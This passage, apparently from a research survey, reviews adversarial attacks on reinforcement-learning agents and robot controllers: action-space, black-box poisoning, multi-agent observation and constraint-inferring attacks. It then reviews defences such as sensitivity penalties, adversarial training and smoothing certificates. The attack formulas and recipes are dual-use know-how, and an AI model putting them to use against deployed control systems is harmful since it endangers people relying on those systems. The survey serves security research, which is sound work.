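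For a fair comparison, the myopic attack received an equal share of the total budget at each step, $b = B/H$. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack noticeably reduced the score of a PPO agent in LunarLander. With a budget of 5, both attacks did, and the look-ahead attack lowered it more. Even the smaller budget allows 0.6 per step, which is not a small perturbation for engine commands that run from −1 to 1.

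Planning may not explain all of the look-ahead attack's advantage. If the $L_2$ version plans five equally large perturbations, the ones it applies have sizes 1.34, 0.83, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.10, while the myopic attack applies 0.6 each time. Some of the extra damage could come from the larger perturbations at the start of each window. Testing a myopic attack with the same uneven schedule would show how much.

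### Attacking without the weights

Knowing the agent's weights helps an attacker who alters actions less than one who alters observations. The harm from an altered action depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond, and an attacker can learn this by practising on a copy of the agent in its environment.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, used an attack of this type to test a training method. The attacker trains a network to estimate the return that follows each action if the worst possible interference continues from the next step on:

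$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\,a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent chooses there. During the attack, the attacker adds the perturbation with the lowest estimate. The attacker needs the agent's actions but not its network's gradient, so the method would also work as a black-box attack, although Nie and colleagues don't present it as one.

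The table shows the average returns of PPO agents. The one-step attack uses the ordinary action-value function, which assumes no further interference.

| Robot | No attack | Random, any size up to the limit | Random, always at the limit | One-step attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| Hopper | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |

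The random columns give a noise baseline, which many studies of observation attacks lack. Random perturbations at the limit reduced the agents' return by 8% to 37%, while the planned attack reduced it by at least 54%. Planning helped a great deal on Ant and Walker2d but hardly at all on Hopper.

Zhang's learned observation attacker left its Hopper agent with 20% of its return and its Walker2d agent with 24%, compared with 46% and 31% under the action attack here. This fits the idea that agents can partly correct for altered commands, but the evidence is weak because the agents differ and limits on changes to sensor readings aren't comparable to limits on changes to motor commands.

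### Pushing the agent towards a chosen goal

The 2020 attack by Lee and colleagues was black-box by design. The attacker has a working copy of the agent and its environment, or a substitute for them, and trains by reinforcement learning. If $d_t$ is the robot's distance from the attacker's chosen goal, the attacker's reward is

$$\|d_{t-1}\| - \|d_t\| - I_t$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the robot is at its own goal and 0 otherwise. Arriving at the attacker's goal earns a reward of 1.

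The researchers trained attackers for 5 million steps against five agents on each of two tasks, Car-Goal and the simpler Point-Goal. All the attackers knew the distance to their chosen goal. Some also saw the agent's observations and actions, and others saw only its actions. A new pair of goals appeared each time the robot reached one. The table shows how many times the robot reached each goal in a 1,000-step episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

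| Task | Attacker reads | Arrivals at the attacker's goal | Arrivals at the agent's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Observations and actions | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point-Goal | Actions only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car-Goal | Observations and actions | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car-Goal | Actions only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Attackers that saw only the agent's actions did better than those that also saw its observations. Lee's team suggest that the actions already contain enough information, so the observations only add noise to the attacker's training. That is plausible, but the result shows only that the smaller input was easier to learn from, and observations may still be useful. Training was unreliable even with actions only. Four of the five attackers learned to earn high rewards on Point-Goal, but only two made clear progress on Car-Goal, so the Car-Goal averages combine a few strong attackers with several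 that barely worked.

### Teaching the agent the wrong policy

The other black-box action attacks are poisoning attacks, which act while the agent is learning. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced LCB-H, an attack for tasks with finitely many states and actions. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to continuous actions with LCBT.

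The attacker wants the agent to learn a target policy, and observes only states, actions and rewards. When the agent's action is more than a set distance from the target action, the attacker replaces it with the most harmful action found so far. The agent's training algorithm has no record of the replacement, so it attributes the poor result to the action the agent chose. Over time, the agent learns that only the target actions avoid poor results.

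To find harmful actions, LCBT divides the range of possible actions in two, then divides the halves again, forming a tree. Each branch has a cautious estimate of the return that its action leads to:

$$L = \hat Q - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} - u_{\text{state}} - u_{\text{action}}$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the average return so far, $n$ is the number of trials and $c$ grows slowly during training. The last two terms allow for differences between the states and actions that the method groups together. The attacker follows the branches with the lowest estimates, so it tries actions that are known to be harmful or have rarely been tried. Once the uncertainty from too few trials is no larger than the uncertainty from the branch's width, the method splits the branch in two.

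Luo and colleagues proved that the share of steps the attacker has to alter shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The proof assumes that the agent's learning algorithm copes well with a changing environment, which standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee. Luo and colleagues tested the attack on a slider moving along a rail and a vehicle on a flat plane, and compared it with a white-box "oracle" that knows the environment and therefore the worst action. The table gives the share of the trained agent's actions that fell within the target range.

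| Task and training steps | Agent's algorithm | Oracle | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, 400,000 | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider, 400,000 | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, 800,000 | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Vehicle, 800,000 | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |

The target range for the slider covers only about 6% of the possible actions, so these agents learned the attacker's policy almost exactly. But the tasks are tiny, and LCBT also divides the possible states into cells, 16 for the slider and 81 for the vehicle, which has two coordinates. The researchers tried a five-dimensional version of the vehicle task too, but even a simple simulated robot like Hopper has 11 inputs, which would require 31 billion cells at nine divisions per input. The attack would need a better way of grouping states before it could work on such a robot.

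### How much damage can training prevent?

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained agents alongside an adversary that interferes with their actions. In one version, the adversary takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step, like someone giving the robot a sudden shove. In the other, the robot always executes a blend,

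$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agents beat ordinary DDPG agents on most of the simulated robots, even without interference, though the takeover version did worse at balancing an inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues tested them with random actions and changes in the robot's mass, so these results don't show how the agents would cope with an attacker trained against them.

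Nie and colleagues later ran that test. They also tried their own method, which trains an agent to do well according to both the ordinary action-value function and $Q_{\text{adv}}$. They retrained the attacker's value estimates for each agent, which makes the test more demanding. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the planned attack.

| Robot | Ordinary TD3 agent | Tessler's method | Nie's method |
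|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, agents trained by Tessler's method did worse without an attack than ordinary agents did under attack. Nie and colleagues tuned their own rival method for each task, so Tessler's might do better with more careful tuning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) builds on the blended version but adapts the strength of the interference during training instead of keeping it fixed. Nie's method gave the best results throughout, but its gains under attack were modest except on Ant. On HalfCheetah, its agent kept 27% of its return under attack, compared with 30% for the ordinary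 agent, and scored higher only because it started from a higher return.

*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) reports the most favourable results. It trained LunarLander agents under the myopic attack. With an $L_1$ budget, the attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 2.21 to 0.74, while the adversarially trained agents scored 2.39 under attack. With an $L_2$ budget, the scores under attack were 0.60 for ordinary agents and 2.00 for adversarially trained ones.

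By these figures, training prevented all the damage in one case and almost 90% in the other. However, the agents were tested against the same attack they had trained with. They scored higher under attack than without it, which suggests they had adapted to this particular interference.

Lee's team got a more limited result against their targeted attacker. Retraining vulnerable agents under attack cut arrivals at the attacker's goal from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode, but it also cut the agents' arrivals at their own goals when there was no attack, from 11.5 to 9.4. Training agents from scratch under attack didn't work.

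### How rare are black-box action attacks?

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 24 works and marks 14 as involving states or observations and six as involving actions. None of the six is a black-box attack that changes a trained agent's actions. Two copy an agent's policy, one plants a hidden trigger during training, and one works out harmful actions but produces them by altering observations. The other two are the 2019 attacks by Lee's team, which need the agent's weights, and LCBT, which works only during training.

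Luo and colleagues compare six action attacks, and only one of them, the 2020 attack by Lee's team, targets an already trained agent without access to its weights. By contrast, three black-box observation attacks appeared between November 2025 and February 2026 alone: *SEBA*, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* and the attack by Fan and colleagues.

One likely reason for the gap is that action attacks are less of a puzzle, since anyone who can alter a motor command can do some harm without knowing anything about the network. Another is that control engineers had already studied the problem. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on actuator attacks that are undetectable in theory and on controllers that restabilise a system under attack. Tan and colleagues describe attacks that go undetected because they alter commands faster than the sensors take readings, and controllers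 designed to counter them.

This older work addresses much of the same problem, including the basic threat and the aim of performing well under the worst allowed disturbance. It also deals more with detection, which most of the attacks on learned agents don't take into account. But the work that Lee's team cite relies on a mathematical model of the system, and engineers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have an accurate one. Tan and colleagues also doubt that methods for recovering after an attack would work for learned agents, because a learned policy can fail badly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

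## How little can the attacker know?

An attacker can reduce the performance of a team of cooperating agents without seeing anything they observe or do, although in some games the attack does barely more damage than random noise. This attack and two others from 2025 and 2026 do without some of the access that earlier black-box attacks relied on, such as trial queries or recordings of the agent's actions. All three still require the attacker to change what the agents receive, and one needs more access than its description suggests.

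### Making teammates disagree

In August 2025, Andam and colleagues released attacks, since revised, that target teams of agents. Teammates can coordinate only if they agree about what is around them. In the combat game StarCraft, for example, agents do well by all shooting at the weakest enemy. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, they spread their fire and the enemies survive longer.

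The attack called Misalign (mostly "Align" in the latest version) exploits this. The attacker first records the observations of all $n$ agents during normal operation, then trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of the others, $o_{-i}$. The prediction error is

$$J(o;\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i\big\|^2$$

This error is low when the agents have a consistent view of their surroundings. During the attack, the attacker reads the current observations and looks for the changes that make the predictions as bad as possible:

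$$\max_{\delta}\; J(o+\delta;\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every agent}$$

The attacker owns the network, so it can compute the gradient and use PGD. Unlike the eavesdroppers' surrogates, this network doesn't imitate the agent or predict its rewards.

Suppose two agents observe the position of the same target as 5.01 and 5.00, and the network has learned that each agent sees roughly what the other sees. With a budget of 0.1, the attack moves the readings to 5.11 and 4.90. This widens their small disagreement by twice the budget, because the attack can move both readings.

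This objective does not include actions or rewards. The attacker makes the agents' observations inconsistent and hopes that this leads to worse decisions, so it may use some of its budget on inputs that the policies ignore.

The attack needs little data. Andam and colleagues normally recorded 5,000 steps, but found that 1,000 worked about as well as 100,000. The eavesdropping attacks on Atari agents used millions, partly because the observations here are smaller, with at most 351 numbers per agent. A single gradient step was often sufficient, which makes the attack fast enough to run while the agents are operating.

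### An attack that sees nothing

The Hadamard attack doesn't read the observations at all. It gives each agent a fixed pattern of changes, chosen so that the patterns push the agents in different directions. With two agents, opposite directions would create the most disagreement, but three agents can't all be pushed in directions opposite to one another. Andam and colleagues therefore use directions at right angles, which exist for as many agents as there are inputs. The changes have to satisfy

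$$\delta_i^{\top}\delta_j = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Random vectors turned to be at right angles would usually break the budget. A Hadamard matrix avoids this problem because all its entries are +1 or −1 and all its rows are at right angles to each other. Sylvester's construction builds such matrices by doubling:

$$H_1 = (1), \qquad H_{2k} = \begin{pmatrix} H_k & H_k \\ H_k & -H_k \end{pmatrix}$$

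For four agents that each receive four numbers, the perturbations are

$$\delta = \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the change to one agent's observation. Any two rows agree in two places and differ in two, so the products cancel.

Sylvester's matrices exist only in sizes that are powers of two, so if an agent receives $d$ numbers, the attack perturbs only as many of them as the largest power of two that doesn't exceed $d$. For example, it changes 256 of 351 inputs, but only eight of 15.

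### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on three sets of tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, up to four agents collect food on a grid. In a simulated warehouse, four robots fetch shelves. In StarCraft, teams of 5, 10 or 27 agents fight an enemy team. The researchers compared the attacks with a white-box attack, as an upper bound, and with random noise. They tried four kinds of noise and reported whichever did the most damage, a stricter baseline than most earlier papers used.

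| Tasks | Inputs per agent | Misalign | Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (10) | 15 to 18 | Effective, especially when the whole team must surround the food | As good as Misalign or better in most tasks with a limited view |
| Warehouse (6) | 71 to 351 | Effective, but weaker than Hadamard when robots see only the squares next to them | Effective |
| StarCraft (6) | 82 to 285 | Consistent across all games | Little better than noise in three games |

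They give the returns as curves, so there are no exact figures for how close each attack came to the white-box one. They do give figures for how much longer foraging took under the Misalign attack:

| Foraging task on an 8 by 8 grid | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view, whole team needed | +11% | +104% | +227% | +227% |
| Full view | +6% | +52% | +193% | +286% |
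| View of two squares | +5% | +32% | +72% | +72% |
| View of one square | +1% | +2% | +12% | +12% |

The attack seems to fail when agents see only one square around them, but the last row is hard to interpret. Several figures stop rising between budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, probably because the episodes had reached a time limit. Agents with a narrow view find food slowly even without interference, so an attack can't delay them much more. The smallest budgets had little effect in most tasks, and on a larger grid with a one-square view, a budget of 0.15 made episodes about 10% shorter. Without a noise baseline, the figures also don't show how much of the delay came from the misalignment.

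An attack with no information sometimes beats one that reads every observation, which is odd. Andam and colleagues explain that the prediction network is hard to train when the agents' views barely overlap. A poor network may also push the agents' readings in the wrong direction. If it can't predict a target's position, it will guess the average, say 4. When two agents both see the target at 2, the attack moves each reading away from the guess, to 1.9, so the readings are wrong but still agree.

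Misalign does better than Hadamard when the attacker can reach only part of the team. It remained strong when it perturbed at least half the agents, while Hadamard weakened more quickly. One reason is that Misalign targets the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others'. To test this separately, Andam and colleagues applied Hadamard patterns to the agents that Misalign would have picked. This did more damage than picking agents at random in 69 of the 84 combinations of task, budget and number of agents. The extra loss averaged 11.5% of the normal return in foraging and about 6% in the other two sets of tasks, and it reached 58% in one foraging task. But this version requires the attacker to read the observations, so it loses the main advantage of the Hadamard attack.

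### How much of the damage is noise?

The less an attacker knows, the more its perturbations resemble noise, so comparing them with random noise matters more here than for transfer attacks. Kos and Song found that a Pong agent performed severely worse once random noise reached 0.05, and the warehouse and StarCraft experiments used perturbation budgets from 0.03 to 0.2. The tasks are different, but random noise of that size could account for some of the damage.

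Some changes to the observation may also harm many agents regardless of their weights. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) compared perturbations computed for a particular policy with changes that depend only on the task. It concluded that there are many directions in which a small change has a large effect on the agent. If so, an attacker who knows the task but nothing about the network could prepare harmful changes in advance.

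The Hadamard attack beat noise in many of the tasks, but this doesn't show that the right angles are responsible, because the attack also makes larger changes. It changes every input by the full budget, whereas uniform noise changes each input by anything from zero to the budget. In the 100-input example, full-sized changes with random signs typically shift the gap between the two actions by $0.5\epsilon$, while uniform noise shifts it by only $0.29\epsilon$. A Hadamard attack with a budget of 0.10 should therefore do roughly as much harm as uniform noise with a budget of 0.17, even if its pattern makes no difference. Consistent with this, the random action changes that Nie and colleagues tested did more harm when they always used the full budget.

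Full-sized random sign patterns would also be nearly at right angles to each other. With 64 perturbed inputs, any two Hadamard rows differ in exactly 32 places, while two rows of coin tosses differ in 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A comparison with random signs at the full budget, drawn once and kept for the whole episode, would settle the matter. The signs need to stay fixed because a constant change pushes an agent the same way at every step, while fresh noise partly averages out. Besides uniform, normal and exponential noise, Andam and colleagues tried a kind that drifts slowly instead of changing completely at each step, which partly addresses this concern.

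### Learning what a safe controller avoids

An attacker may be able to learn from recordings of an agent behaving well, even when there are no disagreements between teammates to exploit because the agent acts alone. Fan and colleagues attack robot controllers trained to stay within safety limits. An attacker can learn about those limits from what the controller avoids. If a robot never crosses a certain line, even though crossing it would earn more reward, there is probably a rule against crossing it.

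Fan and colleagues recover such rules by inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The attacker trains its own policy to maximise reward, compares that policy's behaviour with the recordings, and marks as forbidden the situations that only its policy enters. Repeating this gives an estimate of the safety rule and a surrogate for the controller. The attacker also learns from the recordings how the robot moves in response to commands. With these models, the attacker can estimate which small change to an observation would make the controller move the robot towards a forbidden state, without sending any trial inputs to the real controller.

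The February 2026 version tested the attack on four simulated tasks, using 100 recorded episodes for each. It compared the attack with four methods that had access to the controller's networks: FGSM, PGD, and two that pushed the controller towards states its networks rated as especially rewarding or especially unsafe. The table gives the safety cost per episode, with a budget of 0.1 for the Ant tasks and 0.2 for the Ball tasks.

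| Task | Safety rule | No attack | Fan's attack | Methods with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Position | Stay on one side of a line | 78 | About 500 | Below 150 |
| Ant Velocity | Keep below a speed limit | 24 | Over 65 | Below 40 |
| Ball Run | Stay in a lane and below a speed limit | 146 | About 180 | About the same for the best |
| Ball Circle | Stay inside a boundary | 0 | About 70 | Less for the weaker ones |

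Ball Circle is the clearest success because the controller had a perfect safety record before the attack. The Ball Run controller was already breaking its rules, so the attack only made it somewhat worse. The large lead on the Ant tasks may be due more to the weakness of the other methods than to the strength of Fan's. In a separate test, an attack that used the true safety costs left the Ant controllers' costs at 66 to 88 and 23 to 25, about where they were without an attack.

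The surrogates were sometimes poor copies of the controller. In Ball Circle, the surrogate earned a reward of 534 and a safety cost of 118, while the controller earned a reward of 92 and a safety cost of 0. The attack still worked, which suggests that even an inaccurate copy can have gradients that are useful to an attacker.

Fan and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage, which an attacker could use to choose a budget in advance. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the estimated safety cost should rise by at most

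$$L_\psi\,\epsilon\,\frac{1 - L_f^{\,T}}{1 - L_f}$$

where $L_\psi$ measures how quickly the estimated cost changes with the observation and $L_f$ how quickly small deviations grow from one step to the next. In four tests on Ant Velocity, the resulting ceilings on the total cost were between 1.5 and 4.3 times the observed costs. But the derivation treats the effect of the changed action on the cost as negligible, and changing the action is how an observation attack does its harm. The formula is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

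The October 2026 revision reports a broader test with 15 conditions, covering four Bullet tasks and one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive at three budgets each. Fan's attack did more damage than every other method with the same access in 12 conditions. In seven of those, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's own estimates of reward and safety cost. The recordings may be easier to get than they sound, because researchers publish demonstrations of safe behaviour to help others train robots.

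### Choosing which agent to attack

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks only one member of a team at a time. At each step, a network trained by reinforcement learning picks the agent to attack and the action to push it towards. The network's reward is the negative of the team's reward. The attacker has also trained a surrogate to imitate each agent. It uses the surrogate's gradients to find a small change to the observation that makes the surrogate choose the harmful action, then applies this change to the real agent's observation. The method divides the work much as PA-AD does between a director and an actor, but uses a surrogate instead of the agent's weights.

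Chen and colleagues, who published the attack in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, describe the setting as "strict black-box", with access only to observations and actions. But the network that picks the target also reads the state of the whole environment and learns from the team's reward. During training, the attacker can take full control of the chosen agents' actions, which the paper compares to a driver overriding a self-driving car. During the attack, the attacker can only alter observations.

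The table compares this attack with random noise on every agent for five of the eight tasks. Lower rewards mean more damage, and the figures in brackets are the largest change to any input.

| Task | No attack | Chen's attack on one agent | Random noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 agents | 20.0 | 9.6 (0.12) | 11.1 (0.33) |
| StarCraft, 27 agents | 19.2 | 13.9 (0.19) | 13.2 (0.39) |
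| StarCraft, "bane vs bane" | 20.0 | 13.2 (0.16) | 12.3 (0.37) |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 | 0.56 (0.12) | 0.59 (0.32) |
| Particles, spreading out | −547 | −1,059 (0.13) | −1,057 (0.32) |

Noise did almost as much damage as the learned attack in most tasks, and more in the two StarCraft games with the largest teams. One agent out of 27 has limited influence on the result, however well the attacker chooses it. But the noise changed every agent's observations, and its changes were two to three times as big, so the learned attack did much more damage relative to how much it changed. The learned attack was also harder to detect. A method that looks for abnormal actions scored between 0.36 and 0.71 against it and between 0.82 and 0.92 against the noise, where 1 means perfect detection.

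It is less clear which part of the method makes it effective. The eight-agent StarCraft team earned a reward of 9.6 under Chen's attack and 14.6 under an existing attack that always perturbs the same agent. This suggests that choosing the agent and the action helps, but the existing attack also computes its perturbations differently. Testing noise of the same size on one well-chosen agent would better show how much the surrogates contribute.

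### What "no knowledge" leaves in place

The table shows what an attacker still needs for each of these attacks.

| Attack | Needed beforehand | Read during the attack | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalign | About 1,000 steps of observations and the range of the inputs | Every agent's observations | All the agents or a chosen group |
| Hadamard | The number of agents, the number of inputs and their range | Nothing | All the agents or a random group |
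| Fan's attack | Recorded episodes and a matching environment with rewards | The controller's observations | The controller's observations |
| Chen's attack | Observations, actions, rewards and control of agents' actions in training | The state of the environment and the chosen agent's observation | One agent at a time |

None of these attacks removes the requirement in the last column. Chen's attack alters only one agent's observations per step, but that agent can change from step to step, so the attacker needs to be able to alter the observations of any agent in the team. The Hadamard attack has to add an exact amount to each of dozens or hundreds of separate inputs, which is demanding access for an attacker who can't read any of them. How realistic that access is depends on the system.

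The attacker also needs the range of the inputs, because a change of 0.1 may be large for one sensor and negligible for another. Even with the range, an attacker who doesn't know what the inputs mean may produce impossible readings, such as 0.1 for an input that can only be 0 or 1. An attacker who sees nothing can't tell whether the attack is working, and so can't adjust the budget accordingly.

Both of Andam's attacks also require multiple agents. With a single agent, Misalign has no other agents' observations to predict from, and the Hadamard matrix shrinks to one row, which is just a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses.

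## Which defences hold, and how well have they been tested?

Some defences keep an agent's return close to normal under small changes to its observations, as long as the changes are not much larger than the limit used in training. Researchers have tested these defences mainly with attacks that use the agent's weights, and rarely with attacks that work by querying the agent. The main defences make the policy less sensitive to small changes, train it under attack, add random noise so that a minimum return can be proved, or try to detect altered inputs. None of them gives much assurance against changes such as a slight rotation of the screen, which a person would barely notice but which can ruin an agent's performance.

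### Penalising sensitivity

The most common defence adds a penalty during training when a small change to an observation would change the agent's action. For a DQN agent whose top-ranked action for observation $s$ is $a^*$, the method SA-DQN, from Zhang's 2020 work, adds

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*),\ -c\Big\}$$

where $B(s)$ contains every observation within the budget. The inner part is the largest lead that any other action can gain over $a^*$. Once $a^*$ stays ahead by at least $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$, the penalty stops falling and training has no reason to widen the gap further.

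Finding the worst observation in $B(s)$ exactly is too slow, so researchers approximate it. PGD finds a bad observation but may miss a worse one, so it can underestimate the danger. Researchers can instead calculate, layer by layer, how high or low each number in the network could go. These bounds overestimate the danger, but they can prove that an action won't change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, compared several such defences with their own, CAR. The table gives average returns in RoadRunner under a ten-step PGD attack. All the defended agents were trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255. RADIAL is another defence that uses bounds. The last column gives the share of frames on which the bounds guarantee that perturbations of up to 1/255 won't change the agent's action.

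| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Guaranteed frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 82% |
| RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 99% |
| CAR with PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 0% |
| CAR with bounds | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76% |

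The last column is the strongest evidence here because it doesn't depend on which attack was used. On a guaranteed frame, no attacker within the budget can change the agent's action, even with access to the weights. CAR with PGD kept 87% of its return at 1/255 but had no guaranteed frames. It may be as robust as that score suggests, with bounds too loose to prove it, or a better attack may defeat it.

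CAR is based on the idea that ordinary training reduces the average error of the agent's value estimates. That average can be low even when the errors are large at observations that seldom occur in normal play, and an attacker can produce those observations. CAR therefore searches for the largest error near each recorded observation, then gives extra weight to the steps where that error is worst. Without the extra weight, the RoadRunner agent scored 36,760 under attack, compared with 48,230 for the full method and 0 for an agent trained on average error. The search near each observation therefore seems to provide most of the protection.

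Li, Zhang and colleagues also proved that the best policy without an attack is also the best one under attack, so robustness need not reduce return, provided that no perturbation can make one situation look like another that requires a different action. The proof excludes cases like Zhang's grid, where a shift of one cell changes the right move. They argue that such cases are very rare in complex tasks.

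On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with an attack budget of 0.15, CAR's agent scored 5,053 without an attack and 4,860 under the worst of six attacks. An ordinary PPO agent scored 5,048 without an attack and −213 under the worst one. But CAR is sensitive to its settings. On Walker2d, changing only how strongly training emphasises the worst steps raised the worst-case return from 1,098 to 4,303, then lowered it to 1,362. The main comparison uses the 4,303 result.

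Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that penalties of this kind make successful attacks rarer but no less harmful. For example, an agent can drive close to a cliff as long as its steering is stable, and a single successful perturbation will still send it over. They propose that the agent instead estimate what the true state might be, given that someone may have altered the observation, and avoid situations where a mistake would be very harmful.

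### Training under attack

Training against an attacker addresses this objection more directly, because the agent experiences the consequences of successful attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says this approach arose because earlier smoothness defences failed against stronger attacks. In the resulting method, ATLA, the agent and a learned attacker take turns training against each other.

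Training for robustness can sharply reduce an agent's return when there is no attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to maximise their return under the strongest attack they could find. They then tried a milder version, BAR-PPO, in which the attacker changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising the agent's return. Each table cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks. The last column comes from the CAR paper, which has several of the same authors and used the same tasks, budgets and attacks.

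| Robot (budget) | Ordinary PPO | Strongest attacker | BAR-PPO | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

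The Ant agent trained against the strongest attacker lost almost nothing under attack, but the training had already cut its normal return by two-thirds. Li, Lv and colleagues think the strongest attacker makes learning harder by lowering the returns of intermediate policies that lead to better ones. In a tiny task they built to illustrate this, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor result.

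BAR-PPO avoids most of that loss. The paper reports that BAR-PPO beats every baseline in worst-case return, but its main table omits CAR, whose worst-case returns, reported ten months earlier, were higher on all four robots.

Belaire and colleagues warn that an agent trained against known attackers may still fail against new ones. A milder form of this problem appears when only the strength of the attack changes. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained HalfCheetah agents against a gradient attack and found that those trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength.

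Their explanation is that the right strength depends on the situation. A robot in an open field can recover from a large perturbation, while one on a narrow bridge may fall whatever it has learned, and then the training teaches it nothing. A reward-preserving attack adjusts for this. If $Q_{\text{normal}}$ is the best return achievable without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest one, the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

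$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

For example, with returns of 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to earn 68. A network estimates the return for 40 possible strengths, and the method finds the largest strength whose estimated return stays above this minimum. It then draws the strength it uses at random, mostly from below that limit.

Agents trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns, both under attack and without one, than agents trained at fixed or uniformly random attack strengths. Schott and colleagues report these results as curves, from three training runs per setting on one robot. The attack in the main test used the agent's own networks, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would remain against an attacker trained from scratch.

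### Certificates from random noise

Certificates promise a minimum return against every attack within a budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The standard method, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation. The defender plays many noisy episodes and measures the share $p$ in which the return reaches some level $C$. If an attacker then adds perturbations whose combined $L_2$ length over the whole episode is at most $\tau$, the share of episodes that reach $C$ is still at least

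$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This works because a perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the distribution of what the agent sees. If 95% of noisy episodes reach $C$, the guarantee falls to 74% when $\tau = \sigma$ and to 36% when $\tau = 2\sigma$. Adding these guarantees up over all levels of return gives a lower limit on the average.

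More noise permits a larger $\tau$ but makes the agent play worse. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reduced this loss in performance by training agents to keep a wide gap between the values of their best and second-best actions. In a version of Cartpole with five-frame observations and $\sigma = 0.4$, this doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Each certificate required 10,000 episodes, which makes the measured shares accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

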